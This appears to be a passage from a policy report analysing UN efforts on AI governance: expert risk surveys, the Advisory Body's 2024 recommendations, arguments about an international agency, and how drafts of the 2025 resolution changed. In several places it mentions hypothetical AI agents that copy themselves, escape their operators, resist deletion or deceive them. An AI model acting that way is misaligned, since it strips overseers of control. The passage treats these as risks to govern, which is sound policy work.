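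She is more than 99 per cent sure that loss of control will not happen in the period the UN asked about, so she ticks "slightly concerned" for it and "very concerned" for medical advice. But multiplying each harm's probability by its death toll gives about 9,000 expected deaths from bad medical advice and about 2.7 million from loss of control, or 300 times as many. Even with the panel's figure for slow AI progress, 0.08 per cent by 2030, loss of control causes more than 20 times as many expected deaths. If most respondents reasoned as she does, loss of control would rank near the bottom even if all of them thought it the worst item on the list.

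The result depends on a small probability that nobody can check. An expert who thinks the chance is a thousand times lower than the panel's 1 per cent would expect about 2,700 deaths, fewer than from bad medical advice, and could reasonably rank loss of control lower. The Pulse Check's scores cannot distinguish this expert from one who accepts the 1 per cent.

### Surveys that asked about catastrophe directly

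In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate the severity of risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may change their answers. For each of 24 risks in their own field, the experts divided their probabilities among five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

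The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. They rated dangerous capabilities in AI systems, including deception and the ability to copy themselves, highest at 21.5 per cent. Misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue unintended goals, was at about 17 per cent, falling to 9 per cent if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. False information, the closest match to the Pulse Check's top concern, was at 12.8 per cent. The order is uncertain because the margins of error overlap and the five risks with the highest average severity were within 0.05 points of one another, but the risks closest to loss of control were no longer near the bottom.

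Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts to name the three risks that concerned them most, which produced a different ranking from the severity ratings. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 8th by concern but 20th by severity. The two rankings are not fully comparable, because the experts rated severity only within their own expertise but chose their top concerns from all 24 risks. Still, the difference suggests that a ranking by concern may be a poor guide to severity.

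These percentages look alarming partly because the threshold for catastrophe was fairly low. A market crash that cost $100 billion would qualify even if it killed no one. The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe even with precautions. The method may account for some of that, since people who spread probabilities over five levels may assign a little to the highest level whatever the risk. The team warns that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated forecasts.

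The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts about a much worse outcome, the death of a tenth of humanity, and they gave much lower figures. With rapid AI progress, the median expert's estimate is 1 per cent by 2030, 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100. With slow progress, it is 0.08 per cent, 1 per cent and 2 per cent for the same dates. In both cases, at least nine-tenths of the risk that the median expert sees this century comes after 2030, beyond the Pulse Check's short horizon.

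## How did the report divide its recommendations between risk and development?

The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence made seven recommendations in 2024, none of which deals only with catastrophic risk. Three are almost entirely about development: a network of training centres, a global fund, and a framework for sharing data. These three take up 54 of the 108 paragraphs that set out the proposals. The other four could serve either concern, depending on how people used them.

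| Recommendation | What it would do | Main concern | Opening for frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientific panel | Publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, quarterly digests on development, and extra reports when needed | Both | Extra reports on new risks (1c) |
| 2. Policy dialogue | Bring governments, companies and civil society together twice a year to compare rules and practices | Both | Voluntary sharing of serious incidents (2c) |
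| 3. Standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and technical standards, and look for gaps | Both | Standards for measuring and evaluating AI systems (3a) |
| 4. Capacity development network | Link centres that train officials and lend computing power and data to researchers and social entrepreneurs | Development | Safety testing as part of the training |
| 5. Global fund for AI | Pay for computing power, data, models and testing tools in countries that cannot afford them | Development | Testing tools (5b) and safety solutions (5c) |
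| 6. Data framework | Agree principles and model contracts for the data that developers use to train AI | Development | None directly |
| 7. AI office | Support the other six and advise the Secretary-General | Both | Early work on risk thresholds |

### Where frontier risk could enter

Clause 1c would have the panel publish ad hoc reports on emerging issues, "in particular the emergence of new risks". If the panel learned that AI agents had begun copying themselves, for example, it could report this at once instead of waiting for the yearly report. But 1c sets no schedule, while 1b provides for a quarterly digest on development. The Advisory Body also wanted someone to watch for signs of uncontrollable AI, and in the closing pages of its report it suggested that the panel commission research on this "as part of its quarterly research digest series". Recommendation 1 reserves that series for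 the Sustainable Development Goals. Perhaps the Advisory Body meant to widen the digests and forgot to change the recommendation.

People who promoted the report described the panel's extra work in different ways. In its press summary, the United Nations promised "ad hoc reports on emerging AI risks" and left out the development digests. The co-chairs, Artigas and Manyika (2024), wrote that the panel could investigate specific issues, such as using AI to discover new materials and treat neglected diseases. The panel could do both kinds of work, but its members would be volunteers with limited time.

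Under clause 2c, governments would voluntarily tell one another about significant AI incidents that "stretched or exceeded the capacity of State agencies to respond". The members compared this to how states share information about nuclear safety and disease outbreaks. Whether an incident qualifies depends on the strength of the state as well as on the incident. An AI-run cyberattack might overwhelm a small island state but be routine for the American authorities, so only the island would have reason to report it. Reporting could help the island get attention and assistance. But the clause does not cover near misses. In the earlier example, engineers found and deleted every copy of an escaped agent. That incident did not exceed any agency's capacity, so their government might never hear of it. Other developers would learn more from such a case than from a disaster, because they would still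 have time to act on it.

The members came closer to frontier risk in box 15, a list of first-year tasks for the AI office, where they proposed "the articulation of risk thresholds and safety frameworks across jurisdictions" as an initial priority topic for the dialogue. Companies that build frontier AI use such thresholds to decide when a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger protection. If governments had taken up this topic first, they would have discussed much the same questions as the summits that began at Bletchley. But Recommendation 2 itself does not mention thresholds, so a delegate who read only the numbered proposals would have missed the idea.

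The standards exchange is useful here because governments cannot check each other's safety claims if they define "safety" differently. The members counted 117 AI standards from the main international standards bodies by mid-2024, up from three in 2018, yet these bodies had no agreed definition of the word. The members did not want the UN to write more standards, but they noted that an eventual agency could base monitoring and verification on formal safety standards.

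Clauses 5b and 5c would let the fund pay for testing tools and for "governance, safety and interoperability solutions with global applicability". The members imagined a "governance stack", a shared set of security and safety tests that would spare small developers the cost of building their own. Their examples of investments, though, were small and medium-sized models, such as one that trains farmers in their own language. A good test for that model would catch bad advice about pesticides, but would probably not help much in finding out whether a frontier model deceives its operators. The wording of 5c is broad enough for the fund's board to pay for research on controlling frontier AI, but the members did not set aside any share of the money for it.

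### The figures behind the equity case

The members' best-known figures are the seven countries that had joined every international AI initiative in their sample and the 118 that had joined none. The seven are the Group of Seven (G7) countries, and because the sample included a statement by G7 ministers, no other country could have joined every initiative. The second figure is more robust, since another 21 countries had joined only one initiative, which means that 139 of the 193 member states had joined one or none. The members left UN texts out of the sample, including the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, so the figures measure exclusion from smaller groups. Participation in those groups also changed, as Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the ministerial statement in Seoul six months later.

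The members reported that none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters was in a developing country, and that only one African country had a cluster in the top 300. They warned in a footnote that most of these machines lack graphics processing units, the chips used to train large models, so the ranking is only a rough guide to who can build advanced AI. They also seem not to have counted China as a developing country, since its Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer was 13th in the June 2024 edition of the ranking.

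The figure on grants is narrower than the main text suggests. McKinsey & Company studied a database of mostly American foundations and found that 10 per cent of their grants for AI projects on the Sustainable Development Goals, from 2018 to 2023, went to organisations based in low- or middle-income countries. A Boston charity building a diagnostic tool for clinics in Malawi would therefore count as American. A larger share of private capital, 25 per cent, went to companies in such countries, but more than nine-tenths of that went to China. The other developing countries received 3 per cent.

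The members also polled more than 120 experts in August 2024 about the benefits of AI. Among those who answered, 46 per cent thought a major positive effect on the Sustainable Development Goals was likely within three years in richer countries, and 21 per cent thought so for poorer ones. The experts also rated 13 obstacles that hold poorer countries back. Weak infrastructure came first, averaging 4.46 out of 5, with access to computing power close behind. The lack of international governance and standards came last, at 3.71. This ranking is awkward for a group asked to recommend international governance, but it supports the case for the network and the fund.

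### What the fund would cost

The members estimated that a fund would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions from companies, but did not show how they arrived at the range. The top of the range was less than 1 per cent of private investment in AI in 2023. The members aimed to "put a floor under the AI divide", meaning a minimum that every country could count on, but did not promise poorer countries the computing power that even rich ones struggle to buy.

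The UN's existing Joint SDG Fund, which supports all 17 goals, raised $57.7 million from about 16 donors in 2023. The new fund would have needed about six times as much even at the bottom of the range. Companies had given the Joint SDG Fund $83,155 since 2017, and nothing in 2023.

In the Global Digital Compact, states asked Guterres for ways to fund AI capacity, and he responded in July 2025 with the United Nations report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). He suggested starting with $1 billion to $3 billion to move a first group of countries out of the lowest of five tiers of AI capacity over two to four years. Countries in that tier have unreliable electricity and internet connections, few usable datasets and very little expertise in government. In 2024, 59 per cent of member states and 84 per cent of the least developed countries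 had no national AI strategy. One of the report's funding ideas was for large technology platforms to donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of relevant transactions.

Safety had a small part in this plan. Guterres defined the minimum each country needs as skills, computing power, data, models, a national strategy and international collaboration, with baseline policies to support "safe experimentation". Trained officials could use that minimum to write guidelines on risk for local companies. The definition included nothing like clause 5c.

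### Inclusion as a condition of safety

The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence gave two reasons in paragraphs 67 to 69 for bringing every country into AI governance. The first was fairness, since AI affects people who have no say in it. The second was that rules made by a few countries would not achieve their aims, including global AI safety.

The second argument is roughly that governments have little reason to apply a safety rule they had no part in writing. Developers can then move to places with looser rules, and stricter governments may relax their own rules to keep them, which the members called a "race to the bottom". Incidents also cross borders, so a government may need urgent help from one that it never invited to the talks. Countries that think differently may notice different threats. The members added in a footnote that red lines (absolute bans on certain kinds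 of AI) will be enforceable only if states everywhere accept them and someone monitors compliance.

This is more convincing for the use of AI than for the training of frontier systems. Very few companies, in very few countries, can afford to train a frontier model, and the United States and China could probably restrain most of that work without the 118 countries outside the initiatives. The members partly acknowledged this in the same footnote, where they observed that advanced systems keep getting more expensive while the cost of any given system falls. But the falling cost also supports their argument, because a capability that only a few companies have today will reach developers in many more countries within a few years. A deal among a few states would therefore work for a time and then need more signatories. An escaped agent could also run copies of itself in any country with a suitable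 data centre, and engineers would need cooperation from governments that had no part in building the system to find and remove them.

Including every state makes agreement harder, a drawback the members mentioned only in passing. They wrote that global governance of every aspect of AI was "impossible and undesirable" because states' interests diverge. The American-led resolution of March 2024 shows how little about frontier AI may remain in a text after the General Assembly has sought consensus on it. The members said a UN dialogue would complement the smaller summits. A few governments could still meet separately to settle details that 193 could not.

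### Safeguards in exchange for assistance

The members found a precedent for combining safety with development in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. In box 16, on lessons from older institutions, they described a "simple" basic trade-off in which states comply with nuclear safeguards and the agency helps them use nuclear power peacefully in return. The safeguards consist of inspections and monitoring, backed by possible Security Council action. The members counted 182 states that had signed comprehensive safeguards agreements.

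The nuclear bargain works partly because each government has something to give and something to gain. A state that wants reactors for electricity could use the same technology to work towards a bomb, so other governments have reason to offer it help in return for a promise not to. With AI, few governments have both something to give and something to gain. A government without a large data centre can promise never to build an uncontrollable system, but this does not make the world safer. The companies and governments that could build one do not need technical assistance, though they might accept inspections in exchange for something else, such as access to markets or data. The members wrote that advanced economies would gain talent and data from helping others, but they did not suggest that those economies should accept checks on their own frontier systems in return.

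They acknowledged other weaknesses in the comparison. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, and states control much of the material, but none of this is reliably true of AI.

Under the members' design, countries would have to do almost nothing in return for help from the network and the fund. The closest the members came to an exchange was to build safety tests into the shared computers and give governments with different rules an incentive to agree on common templates for data and models. Guterres's UN financing report made payments more conditional, but the conditions he suggested were milestones in building AI capacity, so a country would earn its next payment by having more AI. That is a sensible way to run a development fund, but it is nearly the reverse of the nuclear bargain. He also suggested bonds that would encourage countries to develop effective governance frameworks.

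### Do equity and safety compete?

The recommendations on risk and development hardly compete for money. The Advisory Body wanted the panel's experts to work without pay, the dialogue to meet alongside existing UN events, and the AI office to borrow staff from other agencies. It estimated a cost only for the proposed fund. Dropping all the work on risk would therefore have freed almost no money for development, but safety work could have gained a good deal from the fund. Five per cent of the fund's lowest estimated yearly budget would be $17.5 million, enough to pay for a lot of testing. The record of the Joint SDG Fund suggests that the larger problem would be persuading donors to pay for either kind of work.

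The Advisory Body proposed two meetings a year, one with more emphasis on opportunities and the other on risks. The General Assembly later chose a single yearly meeting of no more than two days. If each of the 193 member states spoke for three minutes, they would need over nine and a half hours, most of the working time in two days. Ministers from countries without reliable electricity will probably use their three minutes to talk about electricity rather than risk.

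The evidence is mixed on whether attention to one AI concern reduces attention to others. The Pulse Check suggests that this does not happen with individual experts, since those from outside the West gave higher scores to loss of control as well as to discrimination and inequality. Governments are more constrained. In a country with no AI strategy, one overworked official may handle every AI meeting and be unable to follow both a negotiation about computing power and a technical debate about AI agents. Development spending could help safety here. In Guterres's scheme, second-tier countries differ from those in the lowest tier partly because they can take part effectively in international discussions of AI governance.

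The argument that frontier risk is a rich-country agenda starts from the subjects that the summits neglected. The benefits poll strengthens it, since four in ten experts thought AI was at least ten years from making a major contribution to development in poorer countries. A government could reasonably ask why it should spend scarce diplomatic effort on preventing a disaster that other countries might cause with a technology that has done little for its own people. Small businesses in developing countries also told the members that inconsistent standards raised their costs, and extra safety rules could do the same.

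The opposing argument is that such a government is exposed to the disaster whether or not it has gained anything. Its laws apply only within its borders, and the members noted that leading AI companies often have more influence over how people use their systems than most countries acting alone. When the Pulse Check asked which groups AI might harm in the next 18 months, 46 of the 188 experts who gave a meaningful answer named the global South. A single small state can do little about this exposure, but the Group of 77 could have more effect because its votes could influence what a UN panel studies.

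The aims of reducing risk and promoting development conflict most clearly over sharing the technology. Clauses 5a and 5e would spread computing power and a repository of AI models to countries that lack them, because a local team can adapt an existing model far more cheaply than it can train one. The Oxford and New York researchers had warned the members against such sharing, because nobody can withdraw a model once it is published. The danger is slight with the small models the members had in mind, such as the one for farmers. But the models a modest fund can afford will become more capable every year, and the members did not say at what point the repository should stop accepting them.

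## Why did the report not recommend an international AI agency?

Guterres had allowed but not required the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence to propose a new international agency. Under the terms of reference in annex B of the 2024 report, it "may" offer "detailed recommendations on the functions, form, and timelines" for one. In paragraph 8, the members wrote that they had considered an agency but were not recommending one "currently". They thought that nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers to inspect and enforce, and that few governments wanted to pay for one.

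The Advisory Body returned to the idea of an international AI agency in part 4.E, the last four pages before the conclusion. It listed six tasks an agency might have, including investigating incidents, verifying that states and companies keep their obligations, and coordinating emergency responses. Its only comment on form was that an agency would need a "tailored approach", and the Body gave no timeline.

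### Calls for an agency in 2023

Guterres had raised expectations of an agency on 12 June 2023, when he told reporters that he would be favourable to an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, the nuclear agency. He announced his plan for an advisory body in the same remarks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). The Australian broadcaster SBS reported his caveat that "only member states can create it". SBS also reported that OpenAI had suggested a month earlier that a body like the IAEA could restrict the deployment of AI systems and check compliance.

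In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, delivered in July 2023, Guterres welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity. He named three possible models: the IAEA, which inspects, the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets rules, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which only assesses science. But he wanted the new entity to "establish and administer" agreed monitoring mechanisms, which is more than a scientific panel can do, and he described the Advisory Body as a first step.

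In the same speech he said AI would be harder to govern than earlier technologies because powerful models were already available to the public, people could move AI tools around the world almost without trace, and private companies led the field. These are strong objections to policing how people use AI, because inspectors could never find every copy of a published model. They are weaker objections to inspecting frontier AI developers, since training a frontier model takes a large data centre that inspectors could visit.

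The idea of an agency was still under consideration when the members launched their interim report that December. The United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023) described their proposals as tasks for "a potential institution on AI governance".

### Why the members held back

In paragraph 50 of the final report, the members summarised feedback on monitoring, verification, enforcement and similar functions. Respondents thought that states would first have to take on treaty obligations, and that the case for including such functions in the governance of AI was "not yet made". In paragraph 181, the members drew the same conclusion themselves. They added that member states had not shown "much appetite" for "an expensive new organization", but they did not estimate its cost.

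The argument about treaties is partly right, because an inspector needs a rule to inspect against and a state has to consent before inspectors can enter. But states sometimes build an institution before they agree on the rules. The IAEA now checks compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but states founded it in 1957, eleven years before they concluded that treaty. The members also observed that governments manage some financial risks through international bodies "without recourse to treaties". Without an AI treaty, inspectors would have had no right to enter, but governments could still have created a body to review one another's rules.

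It is also hard to judge how strong the feedback was, because the members did not publish who gave it or how many people agreed. In box 7 they recorded that some respondents asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth". Loss of control had no expert session, so people who wanted an agency for that reason had to argue for it in writing or in other meetings.

Another reason, given in paragraph 182, is that the members had confined themselves to what the UN "could realistically" achieve within a year. The UN could not have set up an agency that quickly. Even the Panel, which is far simpler, had no members until almost 17 months after the report came out.

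### How far up the scale the recommendations go

Figure 5 of the 2024 report ranks seven functions of AI governance by "institutional hardness", roughly how much authority an institution needs to perform them. The members did not match their recommendations to this scale, so the second column of the table is an interpretation.

| Function, from softest to hardest | Closest recommendation |
|---|---|
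| 1. Scanning the horizon and building scientific consensus | The scientific panel |
| 2. Making different rules work together and fit agreed norms | The policy dialogue |
| 3. Mediating between standards, safety frameworks and risk frameworks | The standards exchange, and talks on risk thresholds in the dialogue |
| 4. Helping countries develop and use AI, including liability rules and cross-border training and testing of models | The training network and the data framework, but no liability rules |
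| 5. Cooperating on data, computing power and talent for the Sustainable Development Goals | The network, the fund and the data framework |
| 6. Reporting and peer review | Voluntary sharing of serious incidents, but no peer review |
| 7. Elaborating norms, compliance and accountability | None |

The recommendations therefore stop partway through the sixth function. In paragraph lxviii, the members list verification, enforcement, remedies for harm and the emergency responses proposed in their interim report among the "harder functions" that might become necessary later.

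Global Partners Digital complained that the Advisory Body had abandoned its own principle that "form follows function". In its interim report, the body had set out to decide which functions the world needed and then plan institutions for them. In its final report, it looked for gaps between existing initiatives and proposed ways to fill them, and the result felt to Global Partners Digital like a "plug-in". The criticism is strongest on compliance, which the body had identified as a function without proposing anyone to perform it.

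### Lessons from older institutions

In box 16, the members compared AI with other fields that governments had learned to manage together. They advised against looking for the single best model and asked what they could learn from each institution.

The Advisory Body's members concluded from the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that governments need a shared scientific understanding of a problem before they can accept a common response. They credited the panel's reports with steering climate negotiations towards concrete decisions. Kerry (2024) pointed out in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, a Brookings Institution commentary on a leaked draft, that climate scientists can draw on a vast body of weather observations, while only a small group of experts can see most of the data about AI. A scientific panel on AI will depend on what companies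 choose to disclose. The climate response was also slow to start, and the members themselves wrote that the world had recognised the need for a joint approach "only belatedly".

The members looked to civil aviation as an example of enforcing safety standards through the market. Experts from industry and government write the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, and states can restrict market access for those who don't meet them. A plane from New York can therefore land in Geneva without a new safety audit. Governments could likewise bar the sale of AI models that had not passed a recognised test. Most developers want foreign customers, so this would be a strong incentive to comply. It would not affect models that a company uses only internally, or agents that have escaped their operators. The members also noted that the comparison is limited because civilian aircraft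 are a mature technology and easy to tell apart from military ones.

They also admired the Financial Action Task Force, which the Group of Seven set up in 1989 to fight money-laundering. Its members review one another's controls, and a country or company that ignores its recommendations damages its own reputation. It is not based on a treaty, and it adapted quickly when terrorist financing became a concern. The Financial Stability Board, which the Group of 20 created in 2009, monitors the international financial system and warns of systemic risks. Small groups of large economies founded both bodies, which fits awkwardly with the Advisory Body's members' criticism that AI initiatives left out most of the world. They nevertheless called the Financial Stability Board "nimble, adept and inclusive".

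The task force looks like the most practical of these models for frontier AI. Reviewers could check whether a government requires its developers to test new systems and report accidents, without examining the systems themselves. At first they would only have to visit the few countries where frontier developers work. The members praised this method in box 16 but did not recommend it, because it is the peer review in the sixth function of figure 5.

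The Advisory Body's members learned from nuclear safeguards that global coordination is often vital for monitoring severe risks. They also mentioned CERN, the European physics laboratory, as an example of countries pooling money and talent, but thought AI needed a more distributed approach.

Global Partners Digital and ECNL (2024) had criticised the interim report for listing existing institutions without evaluating how well they work or how they would protect human rights. In box 16 of the final report, the members did draw lessons from existing institutions, but nearly all from their successes. They left out North Korea, which expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon four years later.

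### Red lines without a monitor

In paragraph 197 the members discussed limits on research as well as on weapons. One example was the 1975 agreement among scientists on gene-splicing, which matched the level of containment to the estimated risk and effectively ruled out some experiments that nobody could be sure of containing. The members also mentioned restrictions on human cloning as the kind of red line that AI research "may one day" need.

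In footnote 14, the members made enforcement depend on worldwide acceptance and monitoring. In paragraph 205, they suggested that a global mechanism might "eventually" become essential to formalise red lines. But they had already concluded that the case for a monitoring body had not yet been made. By their reasoning, if governments had agreed on a red line in 2024, nobody could have enforced it internationally.

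The comparison with human cloning may be too reassuring. No worldwide treaty bans human cloning. The General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005, and enforcement depends on national law. That may be enough for cloning because few people stand to gain much from it. Companies racing to build more capable AI have far more to gain from breaking the rules, so they would need closer monitoring.

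The gene-splicing rules are a better precedent for loss of control, because scientists could apply them before anyone was hurt. A similar rule for AI might bar companies from running agents that can copy themselves, except on a sealed network that independent testers have tried and failed to break out of.

### What would justify an agency?

The members named several conditions for going further, most of them vague. Besides the more acute risks already mentioned, they listed higher stakes for opportunities (paragraph lxvi) and risks becoming "more serious, and more concentrated" (paragraph 195). They did not explain whether they meant concentrated in a few companies, a few countries or a few kinds of harm. Even if these conditions were met, they said only that it "might" become necessary for states to "consider" a stronger institution. Box 16 similarly mentions risks becoming "clearer and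 more pronounced".

Paragraph 207 lists three more specific possible thresholds: the "prospect" of uncontrollable systems, the deployment of untraceable ones, and "indications" that superintelligence is emerging. They differ in how much must already have happened, but none requires anyone to have died, so a demonstrated danger without casualties could count.

Governments could argue indefinitely about whether this condition had been met. In the earlier case of the escaped agent whose copies the engineers all deleted, one government could say that the incident proves the prospect of uncontrollable AI. Another could reply that the system was controllable because the engineers regained control. The wording supports both interpretations. To settle the matter, a condition would have to name the test, the testers and the result. For example, it might apply when two national institutes independently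 find that a model can leave a sealed network and resist deletion.

The members also left open who would declare that a threshold had been met. The panel's research and the incidents shared in the dialogue would supply evidence, but any decision to begin a formal process would "naturally" lie with member states. The General Assembly could vote to open negotiations, but each government would then choose whether to sign the result. The governments of countries where frontier developers are based have the most to lose from inspections, and an agency would have little to inspect if they did not sign.

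The members knew that delay could be dangerous, and they relied on scientific assessments and dialogue to ensure "that the world is not surprised". But a warning helps only if governments still have time to act, and the precedents the members cited were slow. They traced the control of chemical weapons from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, a span of 94 years during which armies used poison gas on a large scale. The members could have suggested that UN lawyers draft a treaty in advance for governments to take up in an emergency, which would have cost little and committed no government to anything.

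### The case against an agency

Kerry noted that the leaked draft declined to recommend an agency, but he still thought it gave the UN too much to do. He argued that the Group of Seven had taken the lead because AI was most advanced in its countries, and that small groups of like-minded governments had moved faster than 193 states could. He added that a network of overlapping forums could continue if one failed. He found AI "far from ripe for centralized governance" and complained that the Advisory Body had not specified which risk-management functions were missing.

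This challenge was fair for scientific reports and standards, which several bodies were producing by 2024, but it is less convincing for verification and enforcement. New national safety institutes were starting to test models and the European Union had passed an AI law, but no international body could verify a developer's safety claims or order it to stop.

Other sceptics were more concerned about politics. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, expected AI governance to develop as a "regime complex", a loose set of overlapping institutions. It noted that leadership elections at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose work includes the internet, had become increasingly contentious. Governments would probably fight at least as hard over who ran an agency with the power to inspect AI companies. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence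 Models* (2023) had advised the UN not to rush into enforceable rules, and to use its convening power and moral authority to gain time.

Delay is sensible if dangerous systems are still some way off, but harmful if they are not. Uncertainty about when they will arrive is a reason to start early, because a treaty can take years to negotiate, but also a reason for caution about its text. The Advisory Body's members expected technical breakthroughs that would "dramatically change" AI models, and a treaty written in 2024 might have defined the wrong systems. On balance, they had good grounds for not proposing an agency that governments would have rejected. They had weaker grounds for leaving the conditions for creating one so vague and for preparing nothing in case those conditions were met.

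Calls for binding rules continued in 2025 and 2026, but the two bodies states created, the Panel and the Dialogue, belong at the soft end of the members' scale. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration but UN's Vision Entrenches It*, a commentary on the Panel's first report, argues that UN work on AI has become more willing to criticise the concentration of economic power but remains reluctant to advocate structural reforms. It counts *Governing AI for Humanity* among the earlier examples. The commentary is about who controls computing power, data and talent, but governments unwilling to challenge companies' control of these resources are also unlikely to accept inspectors in those companies' data centres.

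## What changed between the 2024 report and the 2025 resolution, and who wanted what?

Two of the Advisory Body's seven recommendations, the scientific panel and the policy dialogue, became UN institutions in August 2025. Negotiators cut a reference to new risks for humanity, twice removed the task of giving early warning, and never took up the idea of sharing information about serious incidents. They wrote much more about helping poorer countries build AI capacity. The published drafts show when most of these changes happened, but rarely who asked for them.

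### The Global Digital Compact

The first full draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), the "zero draft" of 1 April, already contained commitments to a panel and a dialogue, more than five months before the Advisory Body's final report recommended them. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* traces the Panel to the Advisory Body's recommendation. That is fair only if the interim report of December 2023 counts, since it had argued for regular scientific assessment of AI.

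The Compact's zero draft addressed frontier risk more directly than the version states adopted. Its AI chapter opened by recognising "new risks for humanity, some of which are yet unknown". The Panel would have reported every six months and, "as necessary", provided early warning. Experts from government AI safety institutes, the national bodies that test frontier models, would have joined the Dialogue. The Dialogue would also have promoted safety standards developed through the AI safety summits that began at Bletchley, linking the UN process directly to those talks.

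The zero draft also asked Guterres to set up a Global Fund for AI and Emerging Technologies, with a target of $100 million at its launch in 2025, less than a third of the lowest yearly budget the Advisory Body later proposed for its own fund.

The Compact that heads of state and government adopted on 22 September 2024 contained none of these provisions. It called for a "risk-based" approach to AI governance and committed them to promoting transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight" of AI systems. It tasked the Panel with assessing impacts, risks and opportunities, but set no schedule for its reports. It also promised to help developing countries gain access to AI, and asked Guterres for voluntary financing options in place of the fund.

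The drafters may have cut the phrase about new risks to narrow the subject, without objecting to what it said. The phrase referred to "emerging technologies" in general, and the April draft had a chapter on all of them. By the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), dated 11 July, the chapter heading mentioned only AI. Narrowing the subject would not explain why they also cut early warning, which was one of the Panel's own tasks.

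### From the Compact to the resolution

In November 2024 the president of the General Assembly, Philémon Yang, chose the ambassadors Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor Gómez Hernández of Spain to co-facilitate the talks on the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue, according to Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025). They met member states in January and February 2025 and then circulated the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarised what they had heard without proposing wording for the resolution.

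According to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025), a calendar of the talks, delegates went through the zero draft of the resolution five times between 1 April and 12 May, and through revision 1 three times in the last two weeks of May. Three more revisions appeared by 17 July.

The co-facilitators tried to settle the text with revision 4. In *Letter from the Co-Facilitators*, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) placed it under silence procedure until 1 p.m. the next day, meaning it would go forward unless a delegation objected by then. At least one delegation probably did object, because the adopted text differs from revision 4, and a list of UN documents copied in *AI governance cooperation* (2025) includes a revision 5 of 1 August. The Assembly's president submitted the final draft, A/79/L.118, and the Assembly adopted it on 26 August.

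The tables below show how the text changed through these stages. The entries for the zero draft of the resolution come from its numbered paragraphs, which the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) reproduced beside its own comments. The entries for revision 1 come from a summary, *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), by CADE, a project that helps civil society groups take part in digital policy.

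| Version | Wording on risk | Extra or urgent reports | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact, zero draft, 1 April 2024 | "New risks for humanity"; risk assessments | Reports every six months; early warning | Dialogue to promote "non-military" safety standards |
| Compact, 22 September 2024 | "Risk-based" approach; human oversight | None | Outside the Compact |
| Elements paper, 28 February 2025 | Opportunities, capabilities, impacts and risks | Early warnings; specialised briefs | No mention |
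| Zero draft, 19 March | Opportunities, risks, capabilities and impacts | "Timely and adaptive outputs" | No mention in the numbered paragraphs |
| Revision 1, 15 May | Opportunities, risks and impacts; human oversight | "Timely and responsive" assessments; thematic briefs | No mention in CADE's summary |
| Revision 2, 4 June | As revision 1 | Thematic briefs | Preamble recalls that the Compact is non-military |
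| Revision 3, 24 June | As revision 1 | Thematic briefs | Outside the resolution |
| Revision 4, 17 July | As revision 1 | Thematic briefs | Outside the resolution and the work of both bodies |
| Adopted text, 26 August | As revision 1 | Thematic briefs | As revision 4 |

| Version | Development and capacity-building | Panel size and selection | Dialogue | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact, zero draft | Partnerships on training, data and computing power | Not set | Yearly | $100 million fund |
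| Compact, adopted | Help for developing countries to use and govern AI | Not set | Beside existing UN meetings | Request for voluntary financing options |
| Elements paper | Research on capacity gaps | Open nominations and a selection committee | At least yearly | No mention |
| Zero draft | Panel to identify capacity gaps | 20 experts named by the Secretary-General, 40 advisers elected by the Assembly | Yearly | Voluntary contributions |
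| Revision 1 | Dialogue to identify capacity gaps | 40, named by an appointment committee | Yearly | No mention in CADE's summary |
| Revision 2 | "Capacity gaps" as a topic | 40, proposed by the Secretary-General and appointed by the Assembly | Yearly, up to two days | Existing resources; voluntary contributions |
| Revision 3 | Long clause on access and computing; new paragraph on UN agencies | At most two members per nationality | As revision 2 | Donors to be made public |
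| Revision 4 | As revision 3, with softer wording for UN agencies | At most two per employer or other affiliation | As revision 2 | As revision 3 |
| Adopted text | As revision 4 | At most two per nationality or affiliation | As revision 2 | As revision 3 |

Every text in the sequence refers to the Sustainable Development Goals. From revision 2 on, the stated purposes of the Dialogue's discussions were to enable AI to serve these goals and to close digital divides.

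None of the texts mentions catastrophic, severe or systemic AI risk or loss of control, and neither does CADE's summary of revision 1. The Advisory Body's proposal for sharing information about incidents was never included in a draft.

### How the Panel's task became narrower

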